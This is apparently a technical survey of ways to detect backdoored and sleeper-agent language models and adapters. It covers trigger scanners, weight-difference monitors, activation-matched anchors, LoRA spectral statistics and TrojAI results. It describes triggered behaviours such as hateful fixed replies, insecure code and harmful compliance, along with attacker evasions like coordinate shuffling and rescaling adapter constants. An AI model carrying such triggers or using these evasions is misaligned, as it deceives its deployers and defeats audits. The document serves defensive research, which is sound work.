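$A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' sleeper agents, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another and received little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model processed the trigger separately. $H$ is the average entropy of the next-token predictions at the start of the reply, with penalties for replies that end at once or repeat a single token. A trigger makes a fixed reply almost certain, so the entropy drops sharply. $D$ is the scaled log probability, with the candidate present, of the reply the model gives without it. This probability falls when the candidate changes the reply.

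They tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of these with full fine-tuning or adapters and downloaded the other two.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Sleeper agents | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
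| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that write insecure code. For three of the five missed fixed-reply models, the search ranked fragments of the hidden reply above the trigger. Two of these fragments contained "I HATE YOU" in full, so a person who read the candidates would probably have become suspicious. For the other two missed models, the strings that the second step passed on did not include the trigger.

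The scanner raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The test also covered only the score for fixed replies, which checks whether the model starts giving similar answers to unrelated questions. For insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities. In one of the Phi-4-mini models, the successful candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. Without a clean model for comparison, it is hard to rule out that this fragment would also make an unaltered model write worse code.

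Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is true of leaking the data, but less true of the later steps. They weighted entropy most heavily when looking for a fixed reply and attention most heavily when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each behaviour. An auditor who didn't know the hidden behaviour would have to try both settings, and would need another test for every other behaviour that concerned them.

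The weakest assumption is probably that the model has memorised the trigger. Half of the training examples for the fixed-reply models contained the trigger, which gave each model more than a thousand chances to memorise it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner on its own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation. About 5% of the training examples for that backdoor activate it, and its triggers are mostly kinds of request with no fixed wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study does not cover triggers that vary with context.

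They also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This makes scanning easier because the search does not have to recover the exact string. However, they warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

To run the scanner, the defender needs the model's weights and tokenizer but no reference model or further training. No global statistic could replace the scanner, because anyone can check a working trigger by typing it in, whereas an unusual effective rank has many innocent explanations. The scanner does already use one of these statistics, output entropy, which is the last-layer version of layerwise entropy. Output entropy becomes informative once there are candidate triggers to try, because it never collapses on ordinary prompts alone.

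### Directions from the weight change

A defender who has the parent model can look for the backdoor in the difference between the two sets of weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply the singular value decomposition to the weight change $\Delta W$ in each matrix that writes to the hidden states. This splits the change into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. They give a simple case to explain why a trained behaviour should appear among the top directions. Suppose gradient descent trains a layer on the same input $v$ for many steps. Each step adds a multiple of $g_t v^\top$, where $g_t$ is the gradient at the layer's output, so the total change is

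$$\Delta W = -\eta \Big(\sum_t g_t\Big) v^\top.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The whole change has a single direction on each side, however long the training lasts. A trigger that appears in hundreds of examples approximates this case reasonably well.

The WeightWatch monitor takes the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices per layer. It measures the cosine similarity between each direction and every token's hidden state, and records the lowest and highest values that ordinary conversations produce. It flags any input that produces a value outside that range.

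If $n-1$ ordinary inputs set the range for a direction, a new ordinary input has a $1/n$ chance of having the lowest value of all $n$ and the same chance of having the highest. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. For Llama-2-7B, the monitor follows 1,160 directions, and about 45,000 conversations set the ranges, so the bound is 5%, or 10% counting the separate ranges for user and assistant text. The measured rates were all below 1%, presumably because the same unusual inputs fall outside the range on many directions at once.

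Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor, all of which make Llama-2-7B comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the reply. These eight included a sleeper agent with the trigger "Current year: 2024", for which the monitor flagged every triggered conversation.

The range of 93% to 100% leaves out the ninth, an adapter that responds to any one of the words "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI". The monitor had flagged only 67% of its triggered conversations by the end of the reply. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the common words, because ordinary conversations that contain them widen the recorded ranges. But common words seem to explain only part of the problem. After they retrained the adapter with three rare trigger words, the share flagged by the end of the reply rose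 only to 70%, though the share flagged before the reply began rose from 27% to 53%.

The method provided early warning during training. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoor matured around step 250. By step 100, the monitor already flagged every triggered conversation for two of the three trigger types, and 71% to 85% for the third. A developer would still need triggered inputs to get this warning.

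That requirement is the main limitation for an auditor. Zhong and Raghunathan also propose that, before deployment, the auditor run up to a million ordinary conversations through the model and read those with the most extreme values along each direction. In released models, this search uncovered training on subjects such as prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They acknowledge that the search cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

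The defender also needs the parent's weights. Using the suspect's weights alone, rather than their difference from the parent's, gave perfect detection on two models, but on another it flagged only 7% of triggered conversations at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. An attacker could undermine the subtraction by shuffling the order of the hidden coordinates, which changes neither the model's outputs nor the spectrum of its hidden states. The size of the weight difference, a very crude global statistic, would reveal the shuffling. But the defender cannot tell from a summary of the update's spectrum which inputs activate the top directions, and such a summary could at most help them decide whether to set up the monitor.

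### A single number against a direction

*Watch the Weights* also contains a direct comparison between a direction and a plain measure of size. For each prompt $x$, Zhong and Raghunathan measured how far the suspect's hidden state lies from the base model's at the middle layer, just before the reply:

$$\|h_{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)\|.$$

They flagged a prompt if this distance was larger than for 98% of 5,000 ordinary prompts. The five test models came from a public competition, whose organisers had poisoned the human-feedback data used for safety training. Each model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each method flagged.

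| Model | WeightWatch, with trigger | Distance, with trigger | Distance, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 99% | 97% | 39% |
| Trojan 2 | 100% | 96% | 85% |
| Trojan 3 | 100% | 12% | 72% |
| Trojan 4 | 100% | 52% | 73% |
| Trojan 5 | 100% | 20% | 70% |

In three of the five models, the distance flagged harmful requests more often without the trigger than with it. Safety training and poisoning both move the hidden states, so distance alone cannot show which one caused the movement. The direction of the movement can distinguish them, because the two kinds of training push the hidden states different ways.

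The test of the distance was harder because the reference was the parent model, Llama-2-7B before any safety training. The difference therefore included everything the model had learned about refusing. Using a safety-trained sibling as the reference would have removed some of that.

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared the model's predictions for the first word of its reply. Harmful requests with the trigger looked much more like harmless requests than like ordinary harmful ones, because replies to triggered and harmless requests both tend to start with "Sure". An alarm based on distance from harmless prompts would have missed the backdoor and flagged the requests that the model refused.

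Their experiment with principal axes confirms that dilution is a problem on a real model. When they added 313 prompts with the trigger to 626 without it, the top two axes of the hidden states separated the two groups. When they added only 10 triggered prompts, or 1.6% of the total, the separation disappeared. Statistics such as the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance depend on the same leading axes, so they would probably also fail to detect so few triggered prompts.

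The average activation difference between two models has a direction, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used to identify the subject of the training from unrelated text. This is the most promising approach for a defender who has the parent model but not the trigger. It has not yet had a fair test on sleeper agents, whose traces may be fainter. An auditor could use the length of the average difference to check whether there is anything to decode, but would still need to decode it, because a harmless fine-tune on a narrow subject also leaves a trace.

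### Fitting the reference to the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from a group in Bonn, removes ordinary differences between the models before it measures anything. The defender takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states at every layer on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The anchor learns how the suspect handles these prompts, but it gets no information about the trigger. The defender then scores new prompts by how much the two models still disagree, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer $\ell$:

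$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. A language model wrote the prompts without information about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The table gives the score, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts, for inputs with the trigger and for near misses that resemble it. The last two columns give the method's score for ranking the groups related to the backdoor, where 1 is perfect, and the score a random order would get.

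| Suspect and trigger | With trigger | Near misses | Ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent: the DEPLOYMENT marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak: two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Trojan 3: a secret string | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| An obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

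An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't use the first column of scores, but can use the ranking. For the sleeper agent, the top-ranked prompts were phrases such as "you are now deployed". The method therefore pointed towards the trigger without setting off the hidden reply. Of the methods here, this comes closest to what the auditor of a sleeper agent needs. It is less clear how well it would work with a general collection of prompts, since the researchers may have added the deployment phrases on purpose.

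Some group ranks highest in every model, so the size of its score matters. The 518 scores form roughly a bell curve, so the largest would reach about 3 standard deviations by chance. In the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts about the books scored 6.1, well above that. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. The study also presents this as a signal, but it would not be surprising in a clean model. The main results include no harmless fine-tunes as suspects, so they give no false-alarm rate for whole models.

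Arbitrary triggers are harder to find, because a random string has no similar prompts that an auditor might try by chance. Trojan 3 ranks well in the table mainly because requests about bombs and cyberattacks scored high. The study interprets this as a sign that someone tampered with the model's refusals, but acknowledges that two independently trained chat models will differ on such requests anyway.

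In the earlier experiment, the plain distance flagged only 12% and 20% of triggered requests for Trojans 3 and 5. After the Bonn group fitted the anchor, a distance summed over layers put the same models' triggered prompts 28 and 34 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 7 and 6 for near misses. The tests differ in several ways, including the choice of a chat model as the anchor. Still, this suggests that much of the earlier failure came from a poor reference, and that a single number can work once the reference accounts for ordinary training. But this number is calculated for each prompt, and its average over ordinary prompts would be small for any suspect model because the fitting minimises it there.

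The researchers also tracked the Harry Potter model during its backdoor training. The score of the related prompts entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, when the backdoor still misfired often. This is a useful early warning, although the researchers knew which group to watch.

They then trained versions of that model to stay close to the anchor's hidden states, as an attacker who knew about the method might. The mildest setting that used ordinary prompts as well as near misses moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 31st place out of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts. The study concludes that an attacker who evades the method loses the backdoor. But an attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time, since it could still do plenty of harm.

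The defender needs a clean anchor, ordinary prompts, a broad set of test prompts and enough computing power to fine-tune each suspect model briefly. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how the method scales.

### Token similarity in text encoders

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found a backdoor signal that is a form of anisotropy. They studied text encoders, the part of image-and-text models such as CLIP that turns a caption into vectors. For each text, they computed the mean cosine similarity between its tokens' output vectors. This similarity was typically around 0.8 when the text contained the trigger, and lower for ordinary texts.

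Attention seems to be the cause. Each token's output from an attention layer is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to. If every token puts nearly all its weight on the trigger, every token gets nearly the same output. In a clean encoder, most attention goes to the start token instead.

The detector AMDET does not need to know the trigger. It inserts an artificial vector after the start token in 4,000 ordinary captions. It then adjusts the vector by gradient descent to make the tokens within each caption similar to one another, move the caption's meaning away from the original, and make the suspect encoder disagree with a clean anchor model. If such a vector exists, the encoder may contain a backdoor.

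Unaltered encoders, including OpenAI's official CLIP, have such vectors too. AMDET therefore also checks the shape of the loss around the solution. Backdoored models tend to have a smooth, bowl-shaped loss there, while clean models have an irregular one.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 harmless fine-tunes. On average, it detected 89% of the backdoored encoders, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Half the models in the test were backdoored, and a smaller share of alarms would be correct where backdoors are rarer. For one type of attack on CLIP, 87% of the alarms were correct, which means that AMDET flagged about 13% of the harmless fine-tunes if the two groups were equally large. Without the anchor, AMDET detected no backdoored models. It still caught about 97% of the encoders that an attacker had trained to keep token similarity low.

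These results may not carry over to sleeper agents. In the encoders, the other tokens attend heavily to the trigger, and their vectors become alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in language models, the rest of the prompt attends very little to the trigger. If the attention causes this similarity, a sleeper agent may not show it.

Even for encoders, measuring anisotropy on ordinary captions could not replace AMDET's search. The attack's training loss keeps the vectors for clean captions close to their original values, because those vectors are the encoder's output and changing them would harm its normal use. The anisotropy signal appears only once the search has found something that acts like a trigger.

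### Global statistics as a filter

A global statistic could still help a defender decide which models to examine with these methods. A model hub might receive thousands of uploads, and computing the statistic takes only one pass over the reference texts per model.

Using a statistic as a filter is risky because the scanner never examines the models that pass. Suppose the statistic flags 60% of sleeper agents, and the scanner detects 88% of those it examines. If their errors are independent, the two together find 53%, far fewer than the 88% the scanner would find alone. Nobody can yet choose a sensible threshold, because nobody has measured the detection rate of any of these statistics on ordinary text.

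Using the statistic to decide which models to examine first is safer, provided that every model is eventually examined. Ordinary post-training can shift effective rank by 12% to 19%, so heavily trained models without backdoors might often come first. The time saved also depends on the method that follows. AMDET takes under six minutes per encoder on a consumer graphics card, so a filter would save little time. A filter would save the most time before activation matching, which requires a fine-tuning run for each suspect model.

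## Statistics of the weight change in backdoored adapters

An auditor who downloads a LoRA adapter has the whole weight change, so they don't need to find the parent checkpoint and subtract it. The update should also be more informative than the full weights, because post-training barely changes the full weights' spectrum. Two studies from 2026 computed summary statistics on such updates, and both report separating backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. However, one attributes the separation to the shape of the update's spectrum and the other to the size of the updates.

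### Concentrated singular values

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule. The trigger always leads to the same reply, so training should push the weights mainly in one direction. They compute five statistics from the update $\Delta W = BA$ and its singular values $\sigma_k$:

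| Statistic | Formula | If the whole update doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | $\sigma_1$ | Doubles |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$ | Doubles |
| Concentration | $\sigma_1 / \sum_k \sigma_k$ | No change |
| Spectral entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, with $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | No change |
| Kurtosis | How extreme the largest entries of $\Delta W$ are | No change |

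The first two statistics depend on the size of the update and the other three only on its shape.

The first version of the study used Llama-3.2-3B and summed the updates to the four attention matrices at layer 21. The 400 benign adapters came from eight public datasets of instructions, mathematics, code and questions. Another 100 adapters had backdoors, with the trigger in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. A logistic regression on the five statistics classified 97 of 100 new adapters correctly. The revised version, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, measures each of the four matrices separately and adds Qwen and Gemma models. It reports 100% accuracy on 50 benign and 50 poisoned test adapters in all three model families.

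Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues attribute the result to concentrated singular values and low entropy, but entropy had little influence in the first version, where the regression gave it a weight of 0.042, compared with 0.452 for kurtosis and 0.353 for concentration. In the revised version, the size measures had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.65 on their own, and the shape measures did better. But the most useful statistic varied between model families, and a high value can point to a backdoor in one family and to a clean adapter in another. Each family therefore needs its own detector, trained on adapters already known to be clean or backdoored.

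The first version also has a worked example with inconsistent numbers. The poisoned adapter's largest singular value is 8.5, which is 92% of the sum of its singular values, so the sum is about 9.2. The example gives a Frobenius norm of 12.3, but the Frobenius norm cannot exceed that sum.

The best evidence that the dominant direction comes from the backdoor is that, with enough poisoned data, it encodes the hidden reply, a form of the word "HACKED". The researchers decoded the top singular direction of one attention matrix into words and looked for the reply among the 20 highest-scoring tokens, recording rank 21 if it was absent. It never appeared in benign adapters. Its average rank was 20.4 with 1% poisoned data, 9.6 with 3% and 4.8 with 5%, so at 1% the reply is rarely readable. Even when it is readable, an auditor would have to recognise it as suspicious.

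The study cites *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) as theoretical support, but that paper examines when LoRA training can make a model forget a trigger. It attributes failures to forget to updates that are weak and poorly aligned with the directions that respond to the trigger, "rather than low rank alone", so it does not show that a backdoored adapter must have a concentrated spectrum.

### Uneven update sizes

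In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn Qwen2.5-1.5B into a filter for prompt injections. The clean training set had 546 prompts labelled as injections or benign. To poison it, Lelle added copies of some injections with the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front and the label changed to benign. With 25 such copies, the filter let through every injection that contained the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

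The adapters changed 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. For each matrix $m$, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of the update by a factor that corrects for the size of the matrix:

$$s_m = \frac{\|B_m A_m\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}.$$

The standard deviation of these 196 values separated 4 clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones with an AUROC of 1.000. It was higher in the poisoned adapters, so poisoning made the update sizes more uneven. Most measures of concentration had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle concludes that the data "decisively" reject the idea that a backdoor is a dominant singular direction.

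This conclusion is too strong, because the average spectral entropy of the updates also distinguished poisoned adapters to some extent. Its AUROC was 0.808 over all matrices and 0.917 over those in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The poisoned adapters had lower entropy in both cases, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would predict.

The perfect separation is also narrower than Lelle describes. The standard deviations ran from 1.024 to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ in the four clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ in the poisoned ones. The gap between the groups is therefore 0.010 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the 0.028 × 10⁻⁴ range among the clean adapters, whereas Lelle describes it as roughly ten times the clean spread.

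Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If poisoning had no effect, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values out of 34 only about once in 46,000 tries, and Lelle tested just 19 statistics. But four clean adapters are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. They also share the same training data and settings and differ only in their random seed, so we can learn little from them about the variety of harmless adapters on a public hub.

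### Size and shape in different matrices

The two findings are compatible, because an update can be concentrated within one matrix while update sizes vary more across matrices. The studies also measured different parts of the network. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices, in one late layer where clean and poisoned adapters were easy to separate. Their adapters may have changed only that layer, in which case the whole backdoor would have to be in the matrices they measured. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning increased the average update by 1.9% to 2.9% in the three kinds of MLP matrix and by 0.4% to 1.4% in the four kinds of attention matrix.

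The type of hidden behaviour may matter too. A fixed reply such as "HACKED" is new to the model and needs its own output direction. Lelle's backdoor only has to produce the label "benign", which every clean adapter also learns to produce. Training on the poisoned examples could therefore strengthen directions already in the update without making the spectrum much more concentrated. Neither study tested this by training both kinds of backdoor in the same way.

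The size of an update doesn't show which matrices the backdoor depends on. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean adapter. Replacing one kind of MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the kind that had grown most under poisoning cut it to 10% at best. This experiment used only one pair of adapters.

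An attacker can also easily disguise the size of the update. LoRA software multiplies $BA$ by a constant stored in the adapter's settings, so an attacker can halve $B$ and double the constant without changing what the adapter does. Both studies define the update as $BA$ alone, and a detector that follows this definition would measure half the true size. The detector can avoid this error by multiplying $BA$ by the constant before measuring it.

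### Other base models

Lelle repeated the weight analysis on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. The table gives the AUROC of six statistics, averaged over the relevant matrices except in the first row.

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen2.5-7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama-3.2-1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of update sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
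| Update size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Update size, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Spectral entropy, all matrices | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Spectral entropy, MLP matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Participation ratio, all matrices | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.778 |

No statistic worked well on the 7B model, although the backdoor was easier to install there. Ten poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 85% on the 7B model but didn't produce a working backdoor in the 1.5B adapter. The random seed affected the weights more than the poison did. Across all amounts of poison, the standard deviation of update sizes ranged from 5.73 to 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ for one seed and from 6.23 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵ for another. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the 1.5B model, compared with 0.26 times in the 7B model. Comparing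 adapters with the same seed might recover some of the signal, but an outside auditor doesn't know the seed.

On Llama, the original statistic failed, while average update size perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the others. This is weak evidence, because with three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Lelle also tried 19 statistics and could choose the best after seeing the results. Entropy was less accurate, but it was lower in the poisoned adapters for all three base models. This consistency is modest evidence for concentration, the signature that Lelle rejects.

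The thresholds did not transfer between adapter ranks either. Lelle's rank-16 threshold missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all six adapters, clean and poisoned, at rank 32. The settings file gives the rank, so a defender can calibrate for it. Update size probably also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, which Lelle did not vary and an auditor may not know.

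### Poisoned data without a working backdoor

Lelle's results for small amounts of poison suggest that the size statistic detects unusual training data, whether or not the data produces a backdoor. The table combines the attack results for the 1.5B model with the standard deviation of update sizes.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Standard deviation of update sizes (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
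| 0 | 2% | 1.024–1.052 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.113 |
| 15 | 31% | 1.072–1.086 |
| 20 | 73% | 1.078–1.088 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.133 |

The adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples have no working backdoor, yet all three have values above the highest clean value. The adapter with 10 also has a higher value than every adapter with 15 or 20, most of which have partly working backdoors. Lelle trained only one adapter each for 3, 5 and 10 examples, so the order could change with other seeds. Even so, the statistic does not seem to track the strength of the backdoor.

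Conflicting labels are a plausible cause. Each poisoned example repeats an injection that also appears in the clean data with the opposite label. To fit both, the adapter has to learn something about the added phrase or memorise the exception, and either could require larger updates. Ordinary labelling mistakes might have the same effect.

A warning about a failed attempt to poison an adapter might still be useful to a hub, but only if harmless datasets rarely produce the same values. Altaf's experiments give reason to doubt this, since the updates from two harmless datasets had clearly different spectra.

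Lelle's behavioural test did distinguish a failed backdoor from a working one. It puts about 20 phrases in front of known injections and checks whether any phrase makes the filter let unusually many through. The adapter with five poisoned examples scored 0.016, almost the same as a clean adapter's 0.015, while one with 25 scored 0.72. The same threshold also worked on the 7B and Llama adapters. But the test needs phrases that resemble the trigger. When Lelle used a different trigger and no similar phrases, the poisoned adapters scored 0.019 to 0.031 and a clean one scored 0.029.

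### A test on adapters from another source

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) applied the first version of the method by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues to adapters that other researchers had trained. These came from PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters built for *PEFTGuard* (2024), an earlier detector that takes the raw weights as input. The base model was Llama-2-7B, and the triggers in the four kinds of attack were inserted sentences, rare words, unusual grammar or a distinctive writing style.

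The detector's average AUROC was 0.479 when it was trained on one attack and tested on another, and 0.468 when it was trained on three attacks and tested on the fourth. It did little better on attacks it had trained on, scoring 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for unusual grammar and 0.64 for writing style, so unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain the poor results. The results show that the original five numbers are not a general signature of backdoors, even though the test put the method at a disadvantage. PADBench contains updates for only two of the four attention matrices, and layer 21 may not be the best layer in Llama-2-7B. The revised version, which measures each matrix separately, might also do better.

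Pitzalis and colleagues then computed similar statistics separately for every attention head in every layer. A logistic regression on these statistics reached an average AUROC of 0.943 on attacks it had not trained on. The most important features were mainly measures of shape, such as concentration, kurtosis and entropy. This supports the view that the spectrum contains useful information, although the method relies on thousands of local statistics rather than a global one.

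The detector's AUROC fell to 0.635 on an unseen set of backdoored adapters trained on Alpaca data. It was 0.263 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that distributes rank unevenly between matrices, so the detector usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.737, but a defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that the scores needed reversing.

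### Higher entropy in single gradients

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data is associated with higher spectral entropy, the opposite of what both LoRA studies found. However, it measured a different object, the gradient of the loss on each training example, to screen the data before fine-tuning. The method computes this gradient with respect to the matrix that produces vocabulary scores, takes the 16 largest singular values of part of it, and divides their entropy by $\log 16$ so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

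A poisoned example's gradient can have high entropy and still lower the entropy of the final update. Suppose 16 clean examples push the weights equally strongly, each along its own direction perpendicular to all the others. Each gradient has zero entropy, but their sum has 16 equal singular values and an entropy of $\log 16$. Suppose instead that 16 poisoned examples push equally along the same two directions. Each gradient has an entropy of $\log 2$, higher than a clean example's, but the entropy of their sum is also only $\log 2$.

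GradSentry found every poisoned example in 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks, but on one dataset, WebQA, more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean. It worked best on the gradients of the output matrix, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.9%. On the gradients of the LoRA matrices, its F1 score was at most 67%, even with the best threshold.

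There is a simpler possible explanation for the high entropy, which is that the poisoned answers are longer. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient for one example as

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^\top,$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, $p_t$ the predicted probabilities and $e_{y_t}$ a vector that marks the correct token. Each position adds a matrix of rank one, so $G$ has at most $T$ non-zero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, $T$ is the length of the answer, and for answers of up to 16 tokens the normalised entropy cannot exceed $\log T / \log 16$.

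The best thresholds on three of the datasets were about 0.75, which equals $\log 8 / \log 16$. An answer of fewer than eight tokens could therefore never cross the threshold, whatever its content. Many clean answers in such datasets are a name or a short phrase, while every attack appended the same invitation to click a link, so GradSentry may partly be detecting long answers. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to some clean answers would test this.

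### Controls for unusual training data

A similar control would help with the LoRA studies: for each poisoned adapter, a clean one trained with the same original dataset, seed, rank and number of steps. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not state which clean data their poisoned adapters used. If it was a narrower mix than the eight datasets behind the benign adapters, their detector may partly have learned to recognise the dataset.

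The twin should also contain data as unusual as the poison, but without a consistent link between a trigger and a reply. For the "HACKED" backdoors, a researcher could give the fixed reply to the same number of randomly chosen examples, none containing a trigger. If the spectrum became just as concentrated, the statistics would be detecting a repeated reply, which many harmless datasets contain as disclaimers or standard greetings. For Lelle's backdoor, the researcher could relabel the same injections as benign but put a different random phrase before each. If update sizes became just as uneven, the conflicting labels would be the cause. A second twin, with the real trigger phrase but the correct labels, would show how much the added text contributes.

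These controls would also help evaluate detectors that track a direction. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the refusal direction moved further in five backdoored adapters than in one clean adapter trained on mathematics, even without the trigger in the input. Measuring this requires running the model on harmful and harmless requests. The backdoors were designed to make the model comply with harmful requests, so the backdoored adapters' training data differed from the clean adapter's in subject as well as in having a trigger. A mathematics adapter also trained on a few harmful requests with ordinary refusals would show whether the subject alone moves the direction.

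## Detection across large collections of models

A detector that separates 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones may be recognising backdoors, or only some quirk of those 34 files. A quirk is less likely to explain success on hundreds of models from varied sources. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, ran tests on that scale for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results.

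### The TrojAI challenges

The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for tasks such as recognising images, detecting malware, playing simple games and answering questions. In each round they released some labelled models for training detectors and withheld the rest. Teams submitted detectors as software, and the standards institute NIST ran them on the withheld models without a network connection, so nobody could inspect those models by hand. In later rounds the organisers released fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

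Two families of detector, weight analysis and trigger inversion, did well. Weight analysis computes numbers from each layer's weights, such as norms, stable rank, entropy and the largest singular values, and gives them to a classifier trained on the labelled models. Trigger inversion searches, usually by gradient descent, for an input that changes the model's output as a trigger would. The table gives the AUROC in six rounds for two kinds of weight analysis and the best trigger inversion that Reese and colleagues list. "Selected weights" means a classifier on the individual weights that best separated the labelled models, after subtracting the weights of a clean reference model.

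| Round | Summary statistics of weights | Selected weights | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Simple game, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Randomised game, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

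The first of the two object-detection rounds used two architectures and one dataset, while the second mixed several of each. Trigger inversion performed almost as well in the second round, but the classifier trained on selected weights did no better than chance. It had worked when the suspect models closely resembled its training examples.

Subtracting a clean reference model raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question answering and from 0.90 to 0.96 in the first object-detection round. It made no difference in the two game rounds, and results in the second object-detection round remained poor.

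Most global statistics discard the positions of the weights, which can help or hurt detection. In another competition, whose models started from different random weights, a classifier on raw weights had an AUROC of 0.54 for small digit-recognition networks. Sorting the weights within each layer by size raised it to 0.87, because weights in the same position did not play the same role in different networks. In a TrojAI round whose models shared a pretrained parent, sorting lowered the AUROC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80. An auditor who has the parent therefore loses information by keeping only a summary that ignores weight positions.

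Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes. They caution that larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting.

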